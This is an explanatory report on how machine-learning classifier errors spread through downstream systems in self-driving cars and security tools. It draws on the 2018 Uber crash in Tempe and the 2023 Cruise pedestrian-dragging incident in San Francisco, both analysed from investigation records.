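# How machine-learning classifier errors spread into vehicle control and computer security decisions

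## How a classifier's output becomes an action

A machine-learning classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a set of categories. Engineers train it on examples whose categories they already know, and it then labels new inputs, such as "bicycle" for a patch of a camera image or "malicious" for an email attachment. In many uses a wrong label is only a nuisance, as when photo-album software files a few cats under dogs and somebody has to move them. In cars and security products, however, other software acts on the label by braking, steering, quarantining a file or locking an employee out of an account. A component that takes a classifier's output as its input is called a downstream system. When a classifier's error changes what one or more downstream systems do, the result is called a cascade.

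*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of attacks on machine learning and defences against them, describes an autonomous car and a network intrusion detector using the same pipeline. The system collects an input from sensors or stored data and converts it into features, the numbers from which the model computes an output. Something outside the model then interprets the output and acts on it. In the car, the input is a video image, the features are pixels, the output means "stop sign", and the car stops. In the intrusion detector, the input is a stream of network events, the features are flows (summaries of which machines exchanged traffic), the output means "network attack", and the system filters future traffic from the offending address.

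The last step is often ordinary code. An engineer has written a rule to the effect that a stop sign ahead means braking to a halt, and the rule runs the same way whether or not the sign is really there. The chain therefore has no check on the classifier except where somebody has built one. (Some driving models, trained end to end, turn camera images into a path with no separate label in between.)

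### Scores, thresholds and labels

A classifier usually outputs a score for each category, such as 0.48 for bicycle, 0.45 for pedestrian and 0.07 for everything else. The scores add up to one, but they can be read as probabilities only if the classifier is calibrated. Under the standard test, given in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions that each have a score of 0.8 should be correct.

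Many networks are poorly calibrated, meaning that their scores don't match how often they are right. Guo and colleagues compared a small, older 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on the same photographs. The small network's average score closely matched its accuracy. The deep network was more accurate, but its average score was well above its accuracy. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the measured loss by pushing the scores higher. A simple fix called temperature scaling, which rescales the model's raw outputs by a single constant, removed much of the excess on most of their datasets. However, they fitted and tested that constant on the same kind of data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that when the data differ from the training data, calibration error rises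 for every model examined, even after temperature scaling. A score of 0.9 may therefore mean a quite different chance of being right in sleet than on a clear afternoon.

To act, a system needs a threshold, the score above which it treats a category as true. Lowering the threshold produces fewer false negatives (the classifier misses something that is there) but more false positives (it reports something that is not there). In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) built a monitor for a lidar object detector, which finds objects using laser range measurements. The monitor raises an alarm when the detector has probably missed a road user ahead. With the threshold set to catch half of the frames containing a miss, the monitor also raised an alarm on 24% of the good frames. False alarms rose to 64% of good frames when it caught 90% of the misses, and to 76% when it caught 95%. No threshold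 is correct in general, and Yatbaz and colleagues recommend choosing one based on how serious a missed error is compared with a false alarm. In a car, that means weighing a collision with an undetected object against needless hard braking in front of the vehicle behind.

A confusion matrix records these errors in a table showing how often each true category receives each label. The table has four cells when there are two categories, and with more categories it shows which ones the classifier mixes up. The consequences of these mix-ups vary widely. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, ask how much it matters if a car brakes for a cyclist it has classified as a pedestrian. The error may not matter at all if braking was right for both, but it could matter if the software expects the two to move differently.

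When the system passes on only the winning label, it discards much of the information in the classifier's scores. An object scored 0.48 for bicycle and 0.45 for pedestrian becomes "bicycle", and so does an object scored 0.99 for bicycle. A downstream component cannot tell the two apart, so it cannot respond to the doubtful detection by slowing the vehicle or, as Guo and colleagues suggest, by relying more on the other sensors for braking. When the top scores are close, a small change in the next image can also flip the label, even though nothing on the road has changed.

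Keeping the scores may not help when the detector misses an object entirely, because the missed object may leave no score and the planning software then gets no sign that anything is absent. Yatbaz and colleagues tested whether a low value for the detector's highest score in a frame could warn of a miss, but it did worse than chance. They suspect that frames with a missed object tend to be crowded, and a crowded frame usually contains at least one object with a high score.

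### The components between label and action

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without continuous human control. A conventional system splits the work among several components. The detector finds and classifies objects in each camera or lidar frame. The tracker links detections of the same object over time and estimates its position and velocity. The predictor estimates where each tracked object will go next. The planner uses the tracked objects and their predicted motion to choose the vehicle's path and speed, and the controller converts that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

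*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) describes how perception errors affect a car's planner and its actions. A false positive makes a safe situation look unsafe to the planner, which may order an emergency stop. A false negative makes an unsafe situation look safe, so the car does not slow down. Many errors do not change what the car does. For example, a phantom object in a neighbouring lane, outside the car's path, may trigger no response. The paper therefore counts an error as safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's safety decision.

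The tracker can absorb an error or make it worse. It stores an object's past states, so one missed frame may not matter. But every tracker must eventually drop an object it no longer detects, and its design determines what happens if the object reappears. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes highway-following runs in which the vehicle ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. These collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared and the controller treated it as a newly detected object.

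Driving is a closed loop, in which each action changes the next input. If a car steers left because of a wrong label, its camera view changes, and the classifier's next errors depend on that new view. A test on a fixed set of recorded images does not measure this effect.

Security products divide the work in a similar way. In detection, a classifier scores a file, message, login or network connection. Correlation software then groups alerts that concern the same machine, account or campaign into a single incident. Its role is somewhat like the tracker's, and it has a similar weakness, because one false alert can make a few innocent events around it look like stages of an attack. The last step, response, is a security action such as quarantine or account suspension. An analyst may decide on the action, or the product may take it without a human decision, which is called an automated response.

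How to respond to a detector's signals is a separate design question from how to detect intrusions. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma in which acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, while ignoring them makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" that govern the response to signals without changing the detector.

### Where a cascade starts

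Ordinary, unintended error is the most familiar source. The model misclassifies a natural input, such as a camera image with glare, an unusual vehicle or a legitimate program that resembles malware.

A classifier's measured error rate is a poor guide to how it will perform under deliberate manipulation. An attacker may alter an input so that the classifier gets it wrong (an adversarial input) or corrupt the examples from which the classifier learns (data poisoning). Papernot and colleagues add that an attacker can tamper with the output after the model has computed it. Accuracy is an average over the inputs that usually turn up. A model can be highly accurate overall but badly wrong on inputs that almost never occur, as they point out, and an attacker can search for those inputs.

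A cascade can also begin with a correct output that the downstream system handles wrongly. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes how this can happen. In one of its examples, a model has adapted to a miscalibrated input signal, so a silent update that corrects the signal can disrupt the model. Suppose a malware classifier gives a score of 0.97 to files that are malicious 80% of the time, and a mail filter blocks everything that scores 0.95 or higher. After the classifier's owners recalibrate it, the same files score 0.80, which is more accurate but below the filter's threshold, so the filter lets them through.

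A classifier's owners may not know that other systems use its output. Sculley and colleagues call these systems undeclared consumers. They often arise because someone needed a signal and found the model's predictions in a shared file or log. Any change to the model, even an improvement, can then affect these systems without the owners' knowledge.

Sculley and colleagues also use the term correction cascade, which is narrower than cascade alone. A team that has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different one trains a second model to take the first one's output and learn a small correction. Another team may then add a third model on top of the second. Each added model is fitted to the errors of the one below it, so improving any single model can eventually make the whole system worse. Sculley and colleagues call this an improvement deadlock. They suggest training the original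 model to distinguish the cases, or building a separate model even though that takes more work.

The same paper also notes that a manually set threshold may no longer be valid after the model updates on new data. It says that a prediction should include information about which model produced it and how to use it, but many systems pass along only a number. The paper draws on engineering experience and gives no figures for how often these problems occur, so it is better evidence that they exist than that they are common.

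### Rare events and false alarms

The base rate, how common the thing to be detected is among all inputs, can matter more than the quality of the classifier. Take a company whose systems record 10 million events a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier detects 99% of malicious events and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that it raises an alarm on one harmless event in a thousand. One day's confusion matrix looks like this:

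| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious events | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless events | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Of roughly 10,100 alarms, 99 are real. That is about 1%. The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem. With base rate b, detection rate d and false-positive rate f, the share of alarms that are real is

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

Here b is 0.00001, and harmless events outnumber malicious ones so much that the second term in the denominator is far larger than the first. Raising detection from 99% to 100% adds one true alarm a day and leaves the share of alarms that are real at about 1%. To make half of the alarms real, the company would have to cut the false-positive rate a hundredfold, to about 0.001%. Overall accuracy does not reflect this problem, since the classifier is right on 99.9% of events and a program that never raised an alarm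 would be right on 99.999%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied the same arithmetic to a small computer installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion touching ten records. Even with perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, only 66% of alarms would be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, around 2% would be. Axelsson expected that operators would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Nobody had tested this in computer security, but studies of control rooms in power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false.

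An operator who ignores alarms still provides a weak check on a classifier's errors, because an ignored false alarm leads to no action. Automated response removes that check. If the company in the example let its software suspend an account on every alarm, the software would make about 10,000 wrongful suspensions a day to stop 99 malicious events. For such systems, Sculley and colleagues recommend action limits, which cap how often the software may take a given action. The cap should be loose enough that normal use doesn't reach it, and reaching it should trigger an alert and a human investigation. This limits the damage when the software malfunctions, though it doesn't improve the classifier.

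### Errors that repeat

Security alarms cause problems because there are so many of them, but in a car the more pressing problem is usually the same error several times in a row. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses three given frames in a row is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or one in 8,000. If instead each miss makes a miss in the next frame 90% likely, the probability is 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0405, or about one in 25. Three misses in a row are then 324 times as likely, even though the detector still misses 5% of frames overall.

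The dependent case is more realistic because consecutive frames show almost the same scene. Whatever caused the classifier to miss the pedestrian (low sun, a parked van, an odd posture) is normally still there a tenth of a second later. With the numbers above, a run of misses lasts ten frames on average, which is one second at ten frames per second. About 19 seconds of unbroken detection separate one run from the next.

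How many consecutive misses the system can tolerate depends on the components downstream. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) consider a stopped car ahead and assume that the tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses and that five more lead to a crash. If misses were independent and each had a 5% probability, the probability of fourteen in a row would be less than one in a billion billion, which an engineer could reasonably ignore. With the 90% dependence, the probability that a given stretch of fourteen frames consists entirely of misses is about 1.3%.

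Piazzoni and colleagues tested the effect in simulation, using Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system. They replaced its perception software with a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of missing the vehicle ahead depends only on whether the previous frame was a miss, as in the example above. They varied the overall detection rate and the length of the gaps in detection. Raising the detection rate above about 75% did not reduce collisions further. The length of the gaps mattered much more. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

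That result does not hold in every situation. In another scenario, a pedestrian crossed the road, and the software detected the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes failed to link the new detection to the previous one. Safety fell as these tracking losses became more frequent. When the chance of a loss approached one half, Apollo could not estimate the pedestrian's velocity, so it could not predict that the two paths would cross and did not brake. The software can treat a vehicle straight ahead as an obstacle without knowing its velocity, but it may have to work out where someone walking in from the side is going before it treats them as one.

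Long-lasting errors also appear in recorded driving data. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) found that one detector failed to match a real car in the lane ahead for about 16 seconds, and that another system tracked a phantom object for 19 seconds. The first detector may not have missed the car entirely, because their method counts a detection more than two metres from the true position as a miss, and a planner might cope with such an offset.

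A system that produces fewer phantom cars can still call for more unnecessary slowing. When Kaul and colleagues compared two systems on the same recordings, one produced 36,239 phantom cars and the other 40,172, but the first system's phantoms lasted longer. The total unnecessary speed reduction they would require was about 50% higher.

### Why accuracy does not settle safety

The usual accuracy test compares the labels for a set of separate inputs with the truth and reports the proportion that match, so it ignores the order of the errors. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own model: in 1,000 frames, one miss lasting 500 frames and 100 misses of five frames each both give an error rate of 0.5, although the consequences on a road would be very different.

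The test also ignores where the error happens. Missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds, by the same amount as missing a car 10 metres straight ahead. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for perception, proposes reasoning about patterns of misperception instead, such as all misses within 20 metres of the vehicle. Raw error counts can exaggerate danger as well as hide it. Kaul and colleagues found that 65% to 93% of the errors they examined fell below their thresholds for a critical event. Even among the missed cars they scored as critical in one dataset, roughly 90% were off the vehicle's path.

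Papernot and colleagues note that test accuracy is informative only if the inputs in deployment come from the same distribution as the test data. New weather, new software and new kinds of attack break that condition. Tests of later components can also be unrealistic. According to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), benchmarks for motion predictors often supply curated perception data without the errors that a real detector would pass along.

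The downstream software would still need testing even if the classifier were perfect. In one scenario, Piazzoni and colleagues placed a pedestrian in the middle of the road and varied the error in the position that Apollo received. The size of the error made little difference, because the system failed even when the position was exact.

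## Tempe, 2018: changing object labels erased a pedestrian's motion history

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental automated driving system. An Uber employee, whom the company called a vehicle operator, sat in the driver's seat to monitor the system and take over in an emergency.

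The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away, and the system tracked her until the car hit her. The system reported no sensor faults, but it identified an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact.

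### The last 5.6 seconds

Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right. She had left the central median and was crossing the area where two left-turn lanes begin. The left through lane was between that area and the right lane, where the car was travelling at about 44 mph.

The table condenses the NTSB's timeline. "Other" was the software's category for unknown objects, and "static" means the software predicted that the object would not move.

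| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Static; not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static; not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Static after each switch; along the left lane when the label holds |
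| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static; not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane, beside the car |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static; partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane, fully in its path |

The car had slowed slightly for a planned right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg. At 0.2 seconds before impact, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

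### Why the predicted paths were wrong

Uber's software predicted an object's path from a goal based on its label and from its tracking history. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of following that lane. The tracking history was the set of places where the system had already detected the object. A single position gives no speed or direction, but several in a row could have shown that Herzberg was moving across the road.

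The software had detected Herzberg for several seconds, but each time her label changed, it stopped using her tracking history and started again from one position, as if she were a new object. The effect resembled the tracking losses that Piazzoni and colleagues simulated, but in Tempe the classifier caused the break in the track.

Under a second rule, the software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", because it could not predict where an unknown object was heading, and assumed they were static. It did not count them as possible obstacles unless they were already directly in the car's path. It therefore treated a person walking towards the lane as stationary and out of the way for as long as the label lasted.

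This assumption also made the system's only evasive plan fail. At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane. The system labelled her "other" and predicted that she would stay still, so it planned to steer around her on the right. But she was walking in that direction, and by 1.2 seconds before impact the plan no longer worked.

A correct label might not have been enough either. According to the NTSB's report, the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks, but it gave them no goal of crossing the road. It might still predict a crossing from their measured velocity, provided that it kept detecting them and labelling them as pedestrians. It never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* instead reported that the software could classify people as pedestrians only near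 a crosswalk, and one less detailed passage in the NTSB's report can give the same impression.

A wrong label can evidently produce a wrong forecast even when it stays stable long enough for the software to build up a new motion history. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed at "bicycle", but the software kept predicting that the bicycle would travel along the left lane. The exact reason is uncertain because, as the NTSB notes, path prediction used more factors than the NTSB's timeline lists, but the goal attached to the label seems to have outweighed the sideways movement.

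Two safety engineers discussed these choices on a mailing list shortly before the NTSB adopted its report. Ladkin, in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* (2019), argued that a competent hazard analysis would have caught both the discarded history and the missing category for pedestrians away from crosswalks. He pointed out that the system had no reliable trajectory while the labels kept switching, so it could not apply a rule that reacts to anything on a collision course, whatever it is. Driscoll questioned why developers care so much about categories when a car mostly needs to separate things it must not hit from things it can, such as blown snow or a plastic bag. Driscoll's distinction is easier to apply to emergency braking that does not depend on the object's class than to long-range prediction, where it helps to know that a cyclist and a parked van are likely to behave differently.

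### Action suppression

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had classified the pedestrian as a bicycle fully in the car's path, which was correct enough. An emergency rule that Uber had added, called action suppression, kept the software from braking.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would require a deceleration of more than 7 m/s², or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) of more than 5 m/s³. Tempe police calculated that the car could decelerate at an average of about 9 m/s² on that stretch of road.

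When the system detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take control during that second but was supposed to notice the danger unaided. IEEE Spectrum described the system as alerting the operator when suppression began, but the NTSB found that it did not.

If the situation was still hazardous after one second and braking within Uber's limits could prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as those limits allowed. If such braking could not prevent the collision, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It would not use maximum braking just to make a collision less severe.

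These rules worked badly together. Suppression began only when the car could no longer prevent the collision within Uber's limits. If the obstacle was real and did not move, driving on for another second made the collision even harder to prevent. The car could then brake hard only if the obstacle moved or the system found a way around it.

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could cause the car to make extreme manoeuvres for no reason. As Ladkin noted, a car that often brakes hard when a human driver would not is likely to get hit from behind. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed unnecessary braking. It accepted that a brief pause might be technically reasonable in an experimental system,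 but objected to combining the pause with not braking for a collision that the car could no longer prevent.

In Tempe, a one-second delay meant to guard against false positives worsened the effects of a false negative. The delay could give a false alarm time to disappear, but the software had not recognised the pedestrian as a hazard until about 22 metres remained, and the car covered about 19 of them during that second. The design also gave its weakest response to late detections, because they require harder braking.

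### Could the car have stopped?

The following calculation is this report's, not the NTSB's. It uses the recorded speeds and Uber's braking limits, and it assumes a steady speed before braking and no mechanical delay in the brakes. Adding up the recorded speeds over time puts the car about 50 metres from the point of impact at 2.6 seconds before impact and about 22 metres away at 1.2 seconds.

At 2.6 seconds the car was travelling at 44.6 mph, or 19.9 m/s. A car with speed v and constant deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/(2a), which at 7 m/s² is about 28 metres. The jerk limit makes the distance longer because, at 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². By then the car has travelled 25.6 metres and slowed only to 15.0 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes another 16 metres, for a total of about 42.

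| Seconds before impact | Distance to impact point | Stopping distance, 7 m/s² at once | Stopping distance with the 5 m/s³ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | about 50 m | about 28 m | about 42 m |
| 1.2 | about 22 m | about 27 m | about 40 m |

If the car had started braking 2.6 seconds before impact, it could have stopped within Uber's limits with about 8 metres to spare. It would have covered those 8 metres in 0.4 seconds, so the last chance for a full stop within those limits passed roughly 2.2 seconds before impact. By then, the label was steady at "bicycle", and the software was predicting that the bicycle would stay in the next lane.

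At 1.2 seconds the car could no longer stop within the limits, but it could have hit Herzberg more slowly. Without the one-second delay, but with the same 5 m/s³ limit, the impact speed would have been 30 to 35 mph instead of 39, depending on how much of the car's slowing for its turn is counted. With the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted later, it would have been a little over 20 mph. The slow build-up of braking therefore mattered at least as much as the delay.

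Slowing down can be enough for a car to avoid hitting someone who is crossing, because it gives the person more time to get out of the lane.

### The disabled Volvo braking system

The XC90's factory-installed City Safety system could warn the driver of a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist and brake automatically if the driver did not respond. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

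Early reports gave a misleading reason for disabling Volvo's automatic braking. Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018), based on the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported that Uber did so to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The NTSB later gave worry about unnecessary manoeuvres as the reason for action suppression. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* gives two other reasons for switching off Volvo's system. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and nobody had designed the brake module to choose between commands from two systems.

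Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done in 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle, based on video of the crash. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver did nothing, the simulated car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

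These results come from the manufacturer and assume that the sensors worked perfectly. They also seem inconsistent with the system's stated limits. According to the NTSB, City Safety's pedestrian function worked at up to 43 mph and could reduce speed by up to 28 mph. The car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph when braking would have begun, and slowing to below 10 mph would have required a reduction of more than 33 mph. A test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, does provide some independent support. Thatcham recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard 2017 XC90 and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that the factory system "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash.

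In Volvo's simulation, automatic braking began at 1.4 seconds, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software identified the emergency on the real road. City Safety's advantage at that point was mostly that it would have braked hard immediately, even for a collision it could only soften.

Ladkin thought it defensible to switch off one of two overlapping safety systems, because engineers who leave both running have to analyse every way the two might interact. He added that the remaining system would surely handle some situations worse than the one switched off. The NTSB criticised Uber for removing City Safety without replacing all of its capabilities.

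### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, rather than the software, as the probable cause. It attributed this failure to her phone, which had distracted her throughout the trip. Records showed that her account was streaming a television show for the whole drive. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before it.

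An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB estimated that such a driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. In a test at the same time of night, a police officer driving the car slowly could see a colleague standing with a bicycle from 194 metres away.

The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively, and lacking measures against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. It attributed all these failures to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's weak oversight of testing.

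Uber had relied on the operator as the main defence in emergencies while weakening that defence in other ways. Until autumn 2017 each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record the system's behaviour. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Cameras inside the cars filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The company already knew that phones were a problem, since it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy over the preceding year and dismissed nine of them. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Uber's self-driving division had a technical system safety team, but no separate operational safety division, no safety manager and no formal safety plan.

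The company's cars had driven the crash route about 50,000 times. The company also expected people to cross away from crosswalks and trained operators to watch for them, but it did not build that expectation into the path predictor.

In *Death By Uber 4*, Green criticises the NTSB for saying that repeated uneventful trips inevitably wear down a driver's vigilance, then naming the driver as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor. The NTSB's own statement that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures supports this objection. But the driver was streaming a show, a serious breach of the rules that few people would call an inevitable lapse. The probable-cause finding is also a weak guide to blame, because NTSB investigations do not assign fault or legal liability.

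Uber did not face criminal charges. Prosecutors said in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable, according to *What's my role?* (Ryan and colleagues, 2024), a paper on responsibility for AI-based systems. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that Herzberg's family had reached a confidential settlement with Uber in April 2018.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had changed most of the rules described above:

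- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and used them to predict its path.
- It could give a pedestrian away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road.
- Uber removed action suppression, allowed emergency braking that would only reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³.
- Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking stayed on. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's braking command should take priority.
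- Each car again carried two people, and a new camera system sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because its cars were then driving a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. At the time of the crash, Uber had been testing at up to 45 mph.

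At the NTSB's request, Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. The new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. It predicted that she would cross the car's path and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact, which would have prevented the crash. The software included other changes besides those listed here, so the simulation does not show which change made the difference. The new tracking rule also remains largely untested, because the updated classifier recognised Herzberg early. The simulation therefore does not show whether the software would have predicted her path if the label had kept changing.

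## San Francisco, 2023: a frontal collision classified as a side impact

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian near Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. About 0.05 seconds later it began to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

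The stationary taxi started moving again because its software had classified the collision as a side impact, although the front bumper had hit the pedestrian. In Tempe, by contrast, the software had kept changing a pedestrian's label, which delayed the car's response to her.

Most of the public evidence comes from a single filing that Cruise (2024) made to California's utilities regulator. It contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, both of which Cruise commissioned. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a vehicle-safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the sequence of events from that filing.

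### From a lost track to a second movement

The pedestrian had entered the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The table condenses Koopman's timeline, with times counted from the moment the taxi hit her.

| Seconds | Taxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | Not given | The system starts tracking the pedestrian |
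| −7.9 | 5.5 | She enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the taxi's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | Not given | The system drops her track; later detections are intermittent |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She enters the taxi's lane, 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.41 | Not given | The software predicts a collision with "occupied space" |
| −0.3 | Not given | Last correct label of "pedestrian" |
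| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | The front bumper hits her; the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | Not given | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | 0 | It starts to pull over, later reaching 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | Not given | A wheel spins against the resistance of her body |
| 5.8 | Not given | The software detects a malfunction and orders a stop |
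| 8.8 | 0 | Final stop |

The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian pointed to a collision almost two seconds before it happened. But the planner checked only whether either of them would enter the taxi's path, not whether they would hit each other.

When the software lost track of her, it could still brake because it did not need a reliable label. It responded to the presence of something in the road and treated it as a possible person. Koopman counts this as one of the things that went right, but the braking came so late that it slowed the taxi by only 0.5 mph before impact.

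### How the impact got its label

After a collision, Cruise's collision detection system estimated its severity and selected a response. Exponent says the choice depended partly on the type of object and partly on whether the impact was at the front, rear, left or right.

In responding to a collision, the system distinguished only vulnerable road users (people outside vehicles) from motor vehicles and other large objects. It treated unclassified objects as vulnerable road users, so losing the "pedestrian" label did not change its response. It evidently had no similarly cautious default for an uncertain location.

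The system located the impact using lidar object tracks from just before contact. By then the pedestrian was so close to the taxi that the lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the resulting track put her beside the taxi instead of in front of it. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a milder response that Cruise called an outermost lane stop. According to Luu's published summary of the full document, Cruise staff wrote in their notes for a meeting with regulators the next morning that the system had detected "a minor collision", for which the designed response was to pull over.

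A map error also contributed. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. With a correct map, the wrong impact label might not have caused the taxi to move. Koopman argues that map errors are inevitable and that the system has to be safe despite them.

The public record does not show whether the component that labelled the impact was machine-learned. Exponent says the component detected a collision when several data streams together exceeded a "dynamic threshold", but the details are redacted. The unredacted text mentions deep learning only for the model that predicted how other road users would move. The side-impact label may have come from hand-written rules applied to an inaccurate track. In either case, an upstream perception error led to the wrong label, and the vehicle acted on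 it as it would have on a trained classifier's output.

### Evidence that contradicted the label

The taxi's data contained several signs that it had hit a person head-on and that she might be underneath.

The taxi's software had followed the pedestrian for 36 seconds and had last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before impact. But the collision detection system relied on the track at the moment of contact, and no later part of the system seems to have detected that a person had just been there and was now missing. The software had also braked for occupied space in front of the taxi, but Exponent's published text does not explain why the position of that space did not override the track.

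A camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them, so the detection could not correct a decision based on tracked objects. In a second paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman infers that the training data had no images of legs sticking out from under the vehicle.

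The software also failed to recognise two signs from the wheels that a person was trapped. Running over the pedestrian activated the anti-lock brakes about 1.6 seconds before the taxi set off again, and a wheel spun while the taxi was dragging her. The wheel speeds eventually differed so much that, according to Luu, the system wrongly reported a failed wheel-speed sensor. That ended the manoeuvre, which could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

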